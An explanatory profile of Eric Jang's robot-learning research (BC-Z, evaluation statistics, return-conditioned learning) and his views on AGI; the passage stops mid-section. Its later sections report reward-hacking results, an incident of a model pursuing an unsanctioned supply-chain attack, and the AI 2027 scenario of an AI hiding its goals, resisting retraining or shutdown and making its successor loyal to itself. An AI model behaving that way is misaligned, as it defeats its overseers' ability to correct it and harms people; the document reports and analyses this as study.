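# Eric Jang on generalization, robots and the path to artificial general intelligence

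## Jang's robot research at Google, 2016 to 2021

Eric Jang is a machine learning researcher who builds robots that learn from human demonstrations and writes essays about where artificial intelligence (AI) is heading. The essays draw readers from outside robotics because Jang treats robots as a test of the wider claim that a large neural network, trained in a simple way on enough varied data, will do things its data never covered. He expects this approach to lead to artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which he means a machine that can do everything a human can. Jang has presented the argument at university seminars and on AI podcasts, and he based ten years of his own work on it.

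Jang studied applied mathematics and computer science at Brown University and joined Google's robotics group in 2016. There he worked on robots that grasp objects and open doors, and he co-led the team behind SayCan, a system in which a language model chooses a robot's next step. In 2022 he moved to Halodi Robotics, a humanoid robot company of about 40 people that later renamed itself 1X, and he ran its AI work until 2026. In *Leaving 1X* (2026), he announced his departure on 21 January and planned a few months of study. He spent part of that time rebuilding AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program, with AI coding tools and a few thousand dollars of rented computing. He published a tutorial on the project in April and taught it at a chalkboard in May in *Eric Jang*, an episode of the Dwarkesh Podcast. On 10 September he returned to the subject of robots in *Smooth Exponentials for Robotics*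 (2026), which describes a field at the start of rapid, steady progress. His CV lists no job after 1X.

### A cup, a bowl and a neural network

To follow a typed instruction such as "place the cup in the bowl" at a cluttered table, a robot arm needs a policy, a rule that maps what it observes to what it does. In Jang's work the policy is a neural network. It takes in a camera image and the instruction, and ten times a second it outputs seven numbers: three for the direction in which the hand should move, three for how it should turn and one for how far the gripper should close. Putting a cup in a bowl takes about a hundred of these decisions.

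Supervised learning is one way to get such a network. A model is trained to reproduce the correct output for each input, such as the right label for a photograph, from examples that include the answers. Imitation learning applies the same method to behavior. A person steers the arm by remote control (teleoperation) and puts the cup in the bowl, while a computer records each image with the action the person chose. Training then adjusts the network until its actions come close to the recorded ones.

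Reinforcement learning (RL) needs no demonstrator. The robot tries something and receives a reward of 1 if the cup ends up in the bowl and 0 if it does not, and the training algorithm makes the rewarded actions more likely. At first the robot has almost nothing to learn from, because an untrained arm will almost never put a cup in a bowl by accident.

A robot that can only repeat its training is of little use, whichever method trained its policy. Generalization means performing well on inputs or tasks that were not in the training data, and it comes in degrees. The cup may be ten centimeters to the left of where it stood in any demonstration, or the table may be in another room. The hardest case is a request for a task that nobody has demonstrated, which Jang's largest project at Google set out to handle.

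### BC-Z

Jang worked on that project, BC-Z, from 2018 to 2021. *BC-Z* (Jang, Irpan and colleagues, 2022) describes a single policy trained on 100 tasks, such as wiping a tray, stacking cups and placing a bottle in a bowl. Seven operators recorded 25,877 demonstrations, or 125 hours of robot time, on 12 robots over five months. The operator stood behind the robot, which was connected to a virtual-reality headset, and moved its arm with a handheld controller.

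Fewer than half of the demonstrations, 11,108 of them, came from people doing a whole task by hand. The rest came from people correcting the robot while it acted. A well-known weakness of pure imitation is that a small error can take the arm into a position that no demonstrator was ever in, so the policy has nothing to copy and makes a larger error. Jang and his colleagues therefore used a method called HG-DAgger, in which a partly trained policy attempted each task under supervision. When the operator thought the robot was about to fail, they held down a switch, steered the arm back on course and let go. The team added these episodes to the data and retrained the policy, and went through this cycle 16 times. With the total number of episodes held equal, a policy trained half on corrected episodes placed a bottle in a bowl 53% of the time, against 27% for one trained only on full demonstrations.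 Across eight tasks, the figures were 47% and 23%.

The policy also needed an input specifying which task the user wanted. Jang and colleagues passed the written instruction through an existing language model that turns a sentence into a list of 512 values, with similar sentences getting similar lists. Numbering the tasks would have been simplest, but the network would not have been trained on the number of a new task. The 512 values rescaled and shifted the internal signals of the image network, so the same picture of a table led to different movements under different instructions. Giving a model an extra input that selects its behavior is called conditioning.

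A user could also specify the task with videos of a person doing it. The team collected 18,726 videos and trained a second network to turn each one into a list of the same kind. With this training alone, the network grouped videos by the objects in view, regardless of what the person was doing with them. The team improved it by also training it to match each video's list to the list for the corresponding sentence.

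For the test, the team split its household objects into two sets and collected 21 of the training tasks with one set and 79 with the other. Most of the unseen tasks combined the two sets, pairing objects with each other or with actions in ways that did not appear in the training data.

| Tasks | Written instruction | Video of a person |
|---|---|---|
| 21 trained tasks | 40% | 24% |
| 28 unseen tasks, four or five distractor objects on the table | 32% | 4% |
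| 28 unseen tasks, one distractor object | 38% | – |

People usually quote BC-Z's average success rate of 44% on 24 unseen tasks, which is higher than any of these figures. That average, from the paper's abstract, covers only tasks on which the robot succeeded at least once. The robot scored zero on four others with one distractor on the table, and including them lowers the average to 38%. One of the four was "place metal cup in red bowl", although the robot succeeded a third of the time at the trained task of placing a ceramic cup in a ceramic bowl. The metal cup appears in the training commands only as a container for other things, so the policy probably had few training examples of lifting one.

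The policy's 32% success rate on new tasks is far too low for a product, but it is close to the 40% that the same policy scored on tasks it had practiced, which makes it better evidence of generalization than it looks. Most of the problems also occurred on familiar tasks. The robot usually moved toward the correct objects and then failed in what the researchers called the "last-centimeter", by not closing the gripper, not letting go, or dropping the object just beside its target. They concluded that clumsy control held the system back more than misunderstood instructions did. The two groups of tasks differ in difficulty, so the eight-point gap only roughly measures how much novelty reduced the success rate. When video specified the task, the gap was 20 points, and the system plainly did not generalize well.

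"Unseen" also has a narrow meaning here. The objects and basic skills were familiar, every instruction consisted of a verb and one or two nouns, and the robots always worked at similar tables. BC-Z showed that a policy can recombine what it has learned, but it gave no evidence that a robot could cope with an unfamiliar kitchen or a skill absent from its training. A side experiment came a little closer to testing unfamiliar surroundings. A separate BC-Z policy, trained only to push open meeting room doors, succeeded 94% of the time on four doors that were new to it, though driving through a door is a far easier control problem than handling a cup.

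The result that best explains Jang's later convictions came from a task the robot had practiced, placing a bottle in a ceramic bowl. A policy trained only on 1,000 demonstrations of that task succeeded 5% of the time, while one trained on all 25,877 demonstrations, most of them of other tasks, succeeded 52% of the time. On four tasks absent from the general policy's training, specialist policies trained on more than 300 demonstrations of a given task failed every time, while the general policy scored 82%, 75%, 33% and 0% with a cluttered table. Seeing these results could easily lead someone to believe in varied data. The comparison doesn't separate the effect of variety from that of volume, though, because nobody trained a specialist on 25,877 demonstrations of one task.

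BC-Z offers no evidence for the other half of Jang's later position, that networks should be large. The team tried image networks bigger than its small standard one, ResNet-18, and saw no improvement. They tried such variations only once or twice, so this is weak evidence against larger networks.

Looking back in 2026, Jang credited BC-Z with pioneering much of what is now standard in vision-language-action models (VLAs), the networks that take images and a written instruction and put out robot actions. His list has five items:

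- generalization to language commands that were not in the training data
- human corrections during operation as a way to improve the policy
- predicting a run of future actions at each step, now known as action chunking
- keypoints, or marked positions in the image, to guide the hand
- a simple image network conditioned on several kinds of input

"Pioneered" is a generous word for some of these. Other researchers had already published both the correction method and the conditioning technique. The BC-Z paper acknowledges this and presents its contribution as a study of whether known ideas would work across many real tasks. Its version of action chunking was also modest. The policy predicted ten further actions, but the robot carried out only the first before looking again. The remaining predictions served as extra training material and let engineers inspect the plan.

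### The price of a success rate

The success rates for individual BC-Z tasks are imprecise, despite the hours of robot time. The paper's margins of error imply that the team tested most of the unseen tasks only 10 or 20 times in each setting. The robot picked up an apple in 20% of attempts with one distractor on the table and in 55% with four or five, the opposite of what one would expect if clutter makes the task harder. The robot had no successes with the metal cup, but if it made only ten attempts, its true success rate could still be about 25%.

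Jang (2021) discusses this problem in the essay *Robots Must Be Ephemeralized*, published in September of that year. Three years earlier, he had opposed robot research in simulation almost as a matter of ideology. He thought the real world was already messy, whereas a programmer had to add every bit of disorder to a simulator by hand. A researcher who wants data on a Rubik's cube can buy one and put it in front of the robot, but simulating a cube that twists properly may take weeks. A policy trained in simulation also has to overcome the "reality gap", the mismatch between simulated and real physics and images. So his team worked mostly on real robots for three years. The project succeeded, but by the end he had changed his mind because he could no longer easily tell whether a new version of the policy was better than the last.

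The arithmetic is that of coin tossing. If a robot's measured success rate is *p* after *N* independent trials, the standard error of that measurement is

√(*p*(1 − *p*) / *N*)

and the 95% confidence interval extends about 1.96 standard errors to either side. The error is largest at *p* = 0.5, which is roughly where a half-working robot sits. With 1,000 trials the standard error is √(0.25 / 1,000), or 0.016, and the interval is plus or minus 3 percentage points. To get within 2 points, *N* has to be 0.25 × (1.96 / 0.02)², which is 2,401. Halving the uncertainty always takes four times as many trials.

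| Trials at a success rate of 50% | 95% interval |
|---|---|
| 10 | ±31 points |
| 20 | ±22 points |
| 100 | ±10 points |
| 1,000 | ±3 points |
| 2,401 | ±2 points |
| 5,000 | ±1.4 points |

Demonstrations in BC-Z took about 17 seconds each. At that pace, 2,401 trials of one task would take a robot nearly 12 hours, not counting the time a person spends putting the objects back. Testing all 28 unseen tasks this way would take some 325 hours, more than twice the robot time that went into the whole training set, and the researchers would have to repeat the trials for the next version of the policy.

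Jang's example uses 5,000 trials, and he describes a field that must either pursue one-point gains that each take that many trials to measure or wait for gains large enough to show up in a few. If anything, he understates the difficulty. Comparing two policies combines the uncertainty in both results, so even with 5,000 separate trials of each, the difference is uncertain by about 2 points either way. A true gain of one point would usually go undetected. Testing both policies under matched conditions reduces this uncertainty somewhat.

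Jang also says that the number of trials grows exponentially with the variety of conditions a robot has to handle. This is true if the researcher wants a separate success rate for every combination of task, room, lighting and arrangement of objects, because the combinations multiply. But 2,401 randomly chosen trials estimate a single overall average equally well for ten conditions or ten million, provided that each trial is an independent draw. Jang considers using such an average but finds it unhelpful in practice, because it does not show whether the robot has improved at one dish and lost the ability to make another. Testing a cooking robot only on banana bread has the same defect.

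His answer is to move as much of the testing as possible into software. The title comes from a word used by the inventor Buckminster Fuller, "ephemeralization", for technology's tendency to do more and more with less and less. A simulator can run 5,000 trials overnight and reset the table by itself. Where building a simulator by hand is too laborious, Jang suggests using recorded robot data to train a world model, which predicts what will happen next, and letting the policy act inside its predictions. 1X later did this, comparing the success rates its world model predicted with those its robots achieved.

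However, running more simulated trials reduces only the statistical error. If the simulated cup slides where a real one would tip over, a million trials will give a precise but wrong answer. The BC-Z team had already run into a version of this problem. They could check a policy offline by measuring how closely it predicted recorded movements, and although this measure tracked real success, policies with similar scores could perform very differently on the robot. In his essay, Jang therefore proposes combining several offline signals and using ordinary statistics to learn how well each one predicts success on real robots, which still requires enough real trials to calibrate them.

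Reinforcement learning also requires a lot of evaluation during training, because the algorithm has to estimate how well the current policy performs every time it updates the policy. In *Just Ask for Generalization*, Jang gave this burden as one of his reasons for preferring supervised learning.

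## The 2021 case for asking a model to generalize

In *Just Ask for Generalization*, published in October 2021, a month after the essay on simulation, Jang recommends a way of building general AI systems. When a problem seems to call for a clever optimization algorithm, he would instead train a large network on many related problems and their solutions, and rely on generalization to solve the original problem.

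Jang's first premise was that large amounts of diverse data do more for generalization than clever assumptions built into a model. If so, he said, how well a model generalizes depends on how fast engineers can feed diverse data into a network big enough to hold it. His main example was DALL-E, OpenAI's image generator, which could draw a banana performing stand-up comedy. He thought the training data contained no such picture. He also cited experiments in which networks that had already memorized their training examples kept getting better at new ones, which older textbooks would not have predicted.

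The choice of training method then depends largely on speed, and supervised learning is fast. A computer can process tens of thousands of examples at once, and the data can come from anywhere. Jang calls networks trained this way "data sponges". He thought RL was poor at absorbing data, but later reasoning models cast doubt on that view.

### Why reinforcement learning costs more

RL looks for the policy with the highest average return, the total reward collected over one attempt. For a policy with parameters θ, Jang writes this as

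R(θ) = E[ Σₜ r(*s*ₜ, *a*ₜ) ]

where *s*ₜ is the situation at step *t*, *a*ₜ is the action the policy takes there, and *r* is the reward. E stands for an average over starting situations. For a general-purpose robot the starting situation includes the task, so the average runs over millions of combinations of task and surroundings.

To improve the policy, the algorithm also needs a gradient, the direction in which to change the parameters so that the return goes up. Nobody can write down how a real kitchen responds to a robot, so the algorithm has to estimate the gradient from trials:

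∇E[R(θ)] = E[ ∇log p(θ) · R(θ) ]

The algorithm draws slightly different versions of the policy from the distribution p(θ), tries each one, and shifts the distribution toward those that earned high returns. Popular algorithms such as PPO vary the actions instead of the parameters, which usually takes fewer trials. Either way, a single failed attempt reveals little about the policy, because the robot may have started in a hard situation or happened to draw a bad action.

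Jang compares this with having an expert on hand who supplies the right action. To get an equally steady gradient, he estimates, RL needs on the order of

O(H(*s*₀) · H(*a*))

times as many attempts. H is entropy, a measure of how spread out a distribution is, so the cost rises with the variety of starting situations *s*₀ and of actions *a*.

He rightly calls this estimate "hand-wavy". Entropy is a logarithm, so a million equally likely tasks have an entropy of only about 20 bits, and the formula taken literally gives a factor of only 20. Jang also says that the algorithm needs the full amount of data at every update. In practice, the noise in many small updates partly averages out, and an algorithm can take a useful step without knowing its success rate to within a few percentage points. His general argument still holds despite these problems. Jang notes that the OpenAI team that trained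 a program to play the video game Dota 2 needed millions of examples per update to keep the noise tolerable.

Offline RL learns from recorded trials instead of running new ones. But many offline methods train a network partly on targets that the network itself predicted, so its errors can compound. Jang's colleagues tried several variations of two such methods on large robotics problems and found them harder to get working than plain imitation.

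### Learn every policy, then request the best

Plain imitation copies bad demonstrators along with good ones. Jang's alternative keeps all the data and labels each attempt with its outcome. The network is trained with supervised learning to predict actions given the label, and the user then supplies the label for the result they want. BC-Z used the same kind of conditioning, but with written commands instead of labels for quality. Jang mentions that the team behind AlphaStar, DeepMind's StarCraft II program, got better results from imitating players of every level, with skill as an extra input, than from imitating experts alone.

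His main example is *Decision Transformer* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2021), which used recordings of games and simulated robots to train the kind of network used for language. At each step, the network's input includes the "return-to-go", the reward still to come in that recording. After training, a person enters a high target and the network chooses an action. The program lowers the target by any reward received after each action.

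On simulated walking robots, where an expert scores 100, Decision Transformer averaged 74.7. CQL, a leading offline RL method, averaged 63.9, and plain imitation averaged 46.4. The gap was larger in a grid world where the agent must pick up a key long before it reaches a door. After training on 10,000 random walks, Decision Transformer succeeded 94.6% of the time and CQL 13.3%. But CQL did much better at the Atari game Q\*bert, scoring 104 to Decision Transformer's 15.

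Chen and colleagues also tested a simpler method, which was to discard all but the best 10% of the data and imitate what remained. It averaged 56.7 across eight robot datasets, against 56.1 for Decision Transformer. Imitating only the successful walks also solved the key-and-door task just as well. So when data is plentiful, asking for a high return helps only about as much as deleting the bad attempts. Learning from all the data worked better when there was little of it. On the Atari game Breakout, with 1% of the usual data, Decision Transformer scored 267.5, while imitating the best 10% scored 28.5.

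Jang hoped that a network trained on data from mediocre policies would go beyond selection and infer what an expert would do. Decision Transformer sometimes managed this. In the game Seaquest, for example, it could exceed the best return in its data when given a higher target. But *Reliable Conditioning of Behavioral Cloning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes a pattern in which performance follows the target up to roughly the best return in the data and drops sharply beyond it.

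D-REX, the method of Brown, Goo and Niekum (2019), in *Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations*, does go beyond its data. It starts from a mediocre demonstrator and works as follows:

1. Train a policy to imitate the demonstrator.
2. Let the policy act while replacing a growing share of its actions with random ones.
3. Assume that more noise means a worse attempt, which ranks the attempts without any human judgment.
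4. Train a network to give the less noisy attempts higher scores.

On most tasks, the scores also tracked quality for attempts better than any in the demonstrations. Jang liked this because ranking is stable supervised learning. His summary leaves out D-REX's fifth step, in which an RL algorithm trains a new policy to maximize the learned score. The new policy beat the best demonstration in eight of nine tasks, using up to 50 million frames of play per game. D-REX therefore shows that generalization can replace a hand-written reward, but it still relies on RL to find the better behavior. In Q\*bert, the RL step found a known loophole that gives almost unlimited points. Brown and colleagues checked the ranking assumption and found that performance fell almost steadily with noise, but *Imitating the Imperfect* (2026) warns that the assumption may not hold in more complex domains.

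Jang condenses the approach into a three-step recipe:

1. Choose a training method that can drive down its error on massive datasets, which means supervised learning.
2. To get a model that does one particular task, train it on many related tasks, then condition it on the one you want.
3. Choose conditioning inputs that divide up the data but still allow for new values. Natural language is a good choice.

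Jang (2021) took up the third step that December in *To Understand Language is to Understand Generalization*, arguing that the structure of language is the structure of generalization. A model that has seen green grass and a red apple should understand "red grass", and a robot that can stack three blocks should manage five. Linguists have names for both abilities. If language models acquire such abilities from text, engineers might "bolt" them onto other systems by placing a pretrained language model between a light input layer and a light output layer. As evidence, Jang cited a study in which a mostly frozen language model did well on vision and protein tasks. He also cited BC-Z, where he credited the sentence encoder with most of the generalization to new tasks. This is suggestive, but BC-Z's commands were already neat combinations of verbs and nouns, so it is weak evidence about abilities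 that words describe badly, such as judging how hard to grip a cup. He also predicted, with 70% confidence, that by December 2026 a record-setting model on a purely visual benchmark would draw on internet-scale language data.

*Just Ask for Generalization* also contains a speculative "recipe for consciousness". A model would first learn to imitate many agents from descriptions of them, and then have to imitate another agent pretending to be the model. Jang expected this to produce a convincing imitation of consciousness, based on the model's understanding of how others see it, but he left most of the details open.

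### When a good result was luck

Suppose a dataset records two actions equally often. Action A returns 10 with probability 0.1 and 0 otherwise, so its average return is 1. Action B always returns 5. Every return of 10 in the dataset came from A, so a model trained on it picks A every time a user asks for a return of 10. The user then gets 1 on average, although B would have given 5.

More data will not cure this, because the model has learned the records correctly. Brandfonbrener, Bietti and colleagues (2022), in *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?*, derived the policy that such a model reaches with unlimited data:

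π(*a* | *s*, *g*) = β(*a* | *s*) · P(*g* | *s*, *a*) / P(*g* | *s*)

Here β is how often the recorded policy took action *a* in situation *s*, and *g* is the return the user requests. For a request of 10, action A gets 0.5 × 0.1 / 0.05, which is 1, and B gets 0.

A request for 5 would have produced B, but Brandfonbrener and colleagues also constructed a case that no request can fix. In round numbers, a good action succeeds 90% of the time but appears in only 10 of 100 recorded attempts, while a bad action succeeds 10% of the time and appears in the other 90. The user can ask only for success or failure. Each action accounts for nine successes, so a model asked for success chooses between them evenly and succeeds 50% of the time, whereas always choosing the good action would succeed 90% of the time.

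They proved a guarantee as well. The average shortfall between the return requested and the return obtained is at most

ε(1/α + 2)*H*²

where ε is the chance that a step turns out differently than expected, α is the share of the data that reached the requested return, and *H* is now the number of steps. In a world without randomness, ε is zero, and the method finds the best policy as long as the data includes attempts that reached the best return. The guarantee weakens quickly on long tasks. Take 100 steps, about as many as BC-Z needed to put a cup in a bowl, with a surprise at one step in a thousand and a tenth of the data reaching the target. The formula then allows a shortfall of 120 when the highest possible return is 100, so it guarantees nothing. That is a worst case, and a real policy may do far better. The researchers also found that the method generally cannot join the good first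 half of one attempt to the good second half of another, which traditional RL algorithms can do.

Paster, McIlraith and Ba (2022), in *You Can't Count on Luck*, traced the problem to the label. They proved that a model can reliably deliver a requested outcome only if knowing the outcome adds no information about how the environment will respond to the model's actions. A return of 10 doesn't meet this condition, because it reveals that the gamble succeeded. Their solution, ESPER, groups the recorded attempts without regard to luck and labels each attempt with its group's average return. In the example above, every use of A would be labeled 1 and every use of B would be labeled 5. The highest return available to request is then 5, and requesting it leads the model to choose B.

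| Task (best possible average = 1) | Conditioning on return | CQL | ESPER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gambling | −0.02 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Connect Four, against an opponent that plays partly at random | 0.80 | 0.61 | 0.99 |
| The puzzle game 2048 | 0.57 | 0.70 | 0.81 |

ESPER's policy still learns by supervised learning, so these results are compatible with much of Jang's recipe. But they undermine the idea that one can "just" ask for generalization, because someone has to construct a label that separates what the agent did from what happened to it. In ESPER, that takes additional networks and a delicate training procedure.

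### Asking for aligned behavior

Igor Mordatch, one of the researchers behind Decision Transformer, reviewed the essay and asked about alignment, the problem of getting an AI system to pursue what its developers or users intend. He pointed out that the field had no good answers yet and that many attempts relied on RL. Jang proposed the same recipe, which was to run the model, label each output by how aligned it was, train on all the labeled outputs, and then ask for aligned ones. He conceded that "just asking the AI to be nice" sounds flippant, but thought that DALL-E and similar models were a reason to take such ideas seriously.

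In *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences* (2023), Korbak, Shi and colleagues tried something very close to this, and they themselves likened it to Decision Transformer. They trained small language models, with 124 million parameters, from scratch on 3.3 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). Software scored every sentence for toxicity and put a "good" or "bad" marker in front of it. The researchers then prompted the trained model with the "good" marker. Its text had an average toxicity score of 0.0011, against 0.0141 for a model trained on the same text without markers. In two further experiments, the markers also reduced leaks of personal information and violations of a style guide for code. The model with markers did about as well as the ordinary one on language benchmarks, though it did worse on a coding test. Deleting the bad text instead reduced ability more in two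 of the three experiments, which supports Jang's preference for keeping bad examples and labeling them.

The protection was partial. When another language model spent ten rounds searching for prompts that would draw out bad text, the scores kept climbing, with no clear sign of leveling off. This is to be expected, since the method deliberately teaches the model to produce both good and bad text.

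A more recent method, inoculation prompting, reverses the request. Developers who have to train on flawed examples add an instruction that asks for the flaw, then leave it out when they use the model. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4.1 on math answers, half in Spanish and half in French. Without an added instruction, the trained model used Spanish about 60% of the time. When they added "You always speak in Spanish" to the Spanish examples, the model answered new questions in French. They also tested the method on emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow fault such as insecure code makes a model behave badly in general. Telling the model during training that it was a "malicious, evil assistant" greatly reduced the general misbehavior with all three datasets they tried.

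A second team was testing the same idea and adopted the name. In their own *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) trained a model on coding solutions that all cheated by hard-coding the answer to a visible test. With two of the four instructions they tried, the model wrote more correct programs than it had before training. They also saw less of the unwanted behavior in tests of flattery, toxic replies and reliance on a misleading pattern in restaurant reviews. Instructions that drew out more of the bad behavior before training tended to work better, with correlations between 0.57 and 0.90 in four of five cases.

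These experiments support an important part of Jang's answer. They show that a model can learn from bad examples without adopting them as its default, provided the training input accounts for what is wrong with them. They also do not need Jang's labels. Wichers and colleagues stress that their method needs only a description of the fault, while earlier methods required someone to sort desired from undesired outputs.

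The technique is fragile, though. Changing "Behave as if the above solution is correct" to "Respond as if" made one instruction much less effective. Two of the six models became more willing to misbehave on request, and Tan and colleagues found that some prompts could still bring out the broad misalignment. According to *Inoculation Adapters* (2026), the instructions often fail to elicit the unwanted trait from the starting model, perhaps because it refuses harmful requests.

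Developers also have to know what the bad behavior is before they can describe it, and Jang's labels have the same limitation. Suppose that 90% of a model's outputs are fine, 5% are openly bad and 5% are bad in a way the labelers miss. The labelers mark 95% as aligned. A model that learns these labels perfectly will, when asked for aligned output, produce the hidden kind 5 times in 95, slightly more often than before. The labelers' mistakes cause the same problem here as the lucky gamble did earlier. Korbak and colleagues could not have detected this, because they graded their models with the same software that had labeled the training text. RL from human ratings has the same problem, and it is arguably worse there because RL actively searches for whatever earns approval.

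Even with perfect labels, a model could recognize that an action is harmful and take it anyway. What a model does when it acts on its own is a practical concern. In *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, the UK AI Security Institute (2026) examined why Anthropic's model Mythos 5 had pursued an unsanctioned supply-chain attack, which reaches its targets through software they rely on. The incident did not test Jang's method, but the method depends on a request for aligned behavior governing what the model does over a long task as well as what it says.

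## The book "AI Is Good for You" and the robots at 1X, 2022 to 2025

Jang began writing *AI Is Good for You* in 2019, while he was working on BC-Z. He thought that researchers had made many breakthroughs on narrow problems, such as translation, but had done too little to combine them. By December 2023 he was discussing the book on podcasts. In its online introduction, Jang calls it a "napkin sketch" of AGI for general readers and, to some extent, a ten-year plan for his own career. His two main claims there are that engineers can build AGI "within the decade" and that, if they do it right, it will be good for people.

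Part I of the book describes the AI of the time, Part II presents six ingredients Jang considers necessary for AGI, and Part III covers the effects on society. The six chapters of Part II are "Artificial Life", "Jungle Basketball", "Human-in-the-Loop Learning", "Just Ask for Generalization", "Learning Robots in the Real World" and "Building an AGI Team". Jang discussed several of them with Daniel Bashir on The Gradient Podcast in January 2024. The episode's outline lists "AGI as a collective intelligence" under artificial life and "from getting correct answers to doing things correctly" under human-in-the-loop learning.

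Jang argues in the introduction that all the ingredients for AGI are within reach, although many researchers believed that machines still lacked a crucial one. He points to the progress of general-purpose models from 2020 to 2023. He also argues that if the nervous system is a specialized computer, it should be possible to reproduce a human mind in silicon. That is a reason to think AGI is possible, but it doesn't show how long AGI will take, so his forecast of AGI "within the decade" depends on recent progress continuing. The phrase could mean by 2030 or within ten years of writing.

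His definition of AGI also changes, from a machine that can do everything a human can to one with the same "aliveness, intelligence, and emotional capability" as a human. The second is much harder to test, because a robot could do all of a nurse's work without anyone knowing whether it feels anything.

### Ten times more labor

Jang stresses abundance more than any other benefit. He expects robots to take over daily chores and AI to provide expert tutors for eight billion people. He also expects AGI to bring modern comforts to everyone and companionship to old people.

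Jang responded to fears about jobs at the end of the Gradient interview, in remarks transcribed on the blog New Savanna. He said the aim was to create a world with ten times more labor, not to replace people with robots. He argued that people who fear for their jobs have no plan for increasing the supply of labor that much, and that the only way to do it, short of multiplying the world's population, is to build a lot of robots. He called this an indirect path to AGI, with robots that reliably do useful tasks as a stepping stone.

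This is a good argument that robots could make the world richer, but it doesn't show that the people whose work they do would share in the gains. If robots multiply the supply of cleaning by ten, many more homes will be clean, but a cleaner's wage may still fall because her employer has a cheaper option. Whether she is better off depends on who owns the robots and how governments tax and spend. Jang did discuss the subject in a December 2023 podcast. The summary in 1X's *Eric Jang, VP of AI, Sharing Insights on Humanoid Robotics* lists the company's approach to "managing workforce disruption responsibly" among the topics, along with critiques of AI safety.

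In the introduction he also acknowledges that powerful machines will bring risks and "power struggles", and he promises that Part III will address job losses and killer robots. The Gradient episode includes about four minutes on AI in the military, just after a segment on technology as a lever in a "negative future".

### Persuasion, and goals nobody chose

*Ultra Instinct* (Jang, July 2025) describes one of these power struggles in detail, starting with how quickly an AI system reacts. Chatbots took about half a second to begin a reply, so Jang calls them 1 to 2 hertz intelligence, meaning they make one or two decisions per second. People in conversation respond at 5 to 10 hertz. A household robot working at that speed could see that someone wants to interrupt, or open a door as a person approaches.

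It would also be better at persuasion. Jang imagines a commuter in 2027 who takes a driverless Tesla to work. Because she doesn't have the most expensive subscription, she has to spend 30 minutes talking to Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's AI company, while it tries to change her mind about politics. A camera scans her face ten times a second, and the model detects whether she has understood an argument or is only nodding politely and adjusts what it says next. She uses Grok for 90% of her job and for medical advice, and goes home to a Grok-powered robot that is "the closest thing you have to a friend".

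Jang calls this "dystopian" and says he would rather not see Musk control all of the technology. His remedy is consumer choice, which he hoped 1X would help to provide. Choice would help with the problem of a single owner, since a passenger could switch to another company. It would do much less about persuasion, because competing companies could all build machines that read faces to help sell things. Jang also wants machines to have this ability. Earlier in the essay he gives the "flash of surprise" on a listener's face as something a good assistant should notice, and in his book he promises robot companions as one of the benefits of AI. The good version therefore differs from the bad one mostly in whose interests the robot serves.

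In all of these cases the machine does what its owner wants. Some people argue instead that a capable system may pursue goals that neither its owner nor anyone else chose. *AI 2027*, a scenario that five forecasters published in April 2025, is one influential statement of this argument. One of the forecasters, Eli Lifland, said in *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (Filan, 2026) that they wrote it because they knew of no good scenarios that followed events all the way through.

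In the scenario, a company writes down the values it wants its AI to have, then trains the AI on long tasks and rewards whatever scores well. Training can reward only behavior that the graders see, and many different goals would produce the same good behavior. The AI ends up caring about succeeding at its work and treats the written values as constraints to get around. It also has a reason to hide this, because whatever its goals are, it will not achieve them if its developers retrain it or switch it off. When the company asks it to design a successor, it tries to make the successor loyal to itself. In one ending humanity is wiped out, and in the other the company notices in time and goes back to a more transparent model.

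None of the steps in this scenario is inevitable, but Jang's replies in these years mostly don't address it. His introduction mentions the question of how people would control an AI smarter than they are, then says he would rather balance the conversation with an optimistic view. He observes that stories of robot uprisings project human ego and vengeance onto machines. He may be right about the stories, but the argument in *AI 2027* requires only that an AI's goal differ from the intended one. "If done right" assumes that someone knows how to do it right. The closest his earlier writing comes to a method is the 2021 proposal to ask a model for aligned outputs, an approach that inherits the labelers' mistakes.

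The underlying disagreement is about generalization, the subject of Jang's own research. An AI that behaves well under supervision must also behave well when it could get away with misbehaving. Jang's experience gives him reason to expect that broad training will carry over to new situations. BC-Z's robots did carry over what they had learned, but their failures, such as dropping a cup, were easy to see. An AI that shares its developers' goals and one that is waiting for a chance to act against them could both behave well under supervision, so success in training is much weaker evidence of how an AI will behave unsupervised.

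### Will robots arrive with the software?

At 1X, Jang worked on the physical half of the plan. The abstract of his talk *Data Engines for Humanoid Robots* (Jang, 2024) describes the company's mission as creating an abundant supply of physical labor. 1X's EVE robots were already guarding customers' sites. The employees who recorded the demonstrations also trained the neural networks, so they learned quickly which data helped.

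In March 2024, in the essay *All Roads Lead to Robotics*, Jang (2024) predicted that AGI in software and AGI in robots would arrive at roughly the same time. He credits the underlying idea to the engineer Nikolaus West. Ordinary software lives in a predictable world, where a program can send data to a server and trust that it will arrive intact. A robot that flips a switch doesn't know whether the light came on, or even whether it flipped the switch. Once language models start handling customer service or ordering taxis, they face the same kind of uncertainty. Jang lists four problems that both fields then share:

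- storing and searching huge amounts of recorded data
- knowing when a model is out of its depth
- predicting the consequences of an action before taking it
- improving from experience

If the engineering problems are the same, he concludes, both kinds of AGI should come at about the same time.

The conclusion does not follow, because two fields can share their problems and still solve them at different speeds. Jang's comparison includes a large difference in data. Language models have too few tokens to train on, while robots record so much video that engineers need ways to extract fewer tokens from it. Testing is also slower for robots. A coding model can run thousands of programs in the time a robot takes to put away a few cups, and the coin-tossing arithmetic from Jang's Google years fully applies to robots. Software has moved ahead since 2024, and in September 2026 Jang still placed robotics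 at the beginning of its rapid progress. The prediction could still turn out roughly right if robots catch up quickly.

The essay's advice on training has aged better. Jang expected the largest models to become so expensive that any company could afford to train one only once. Because nobody can foresee everything such a model will have to do later, he advised first training it to predict all of the data, such as the next piece of text or the next frames of a video. A network trained only to predict a robot's actions from video, roughly as BC-Z had been, might be a poor starting point for other tasks. 1X's later world model, which predicts video, followed Jang's advice.

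Jang also wrote that "the hardware is ready" and that all the other pieces already existed in research papers. Two essays he published that summer show how much he was assuming in each claim.

### The energy in a gearbox

Most humanoid robot companies sell to factories, where a fence can keep people away from the machines. 1X wanted to put its robot NEO in homes. In *Motor Physics*, published in August 2024, Jang explains why a home robot needs different motors.

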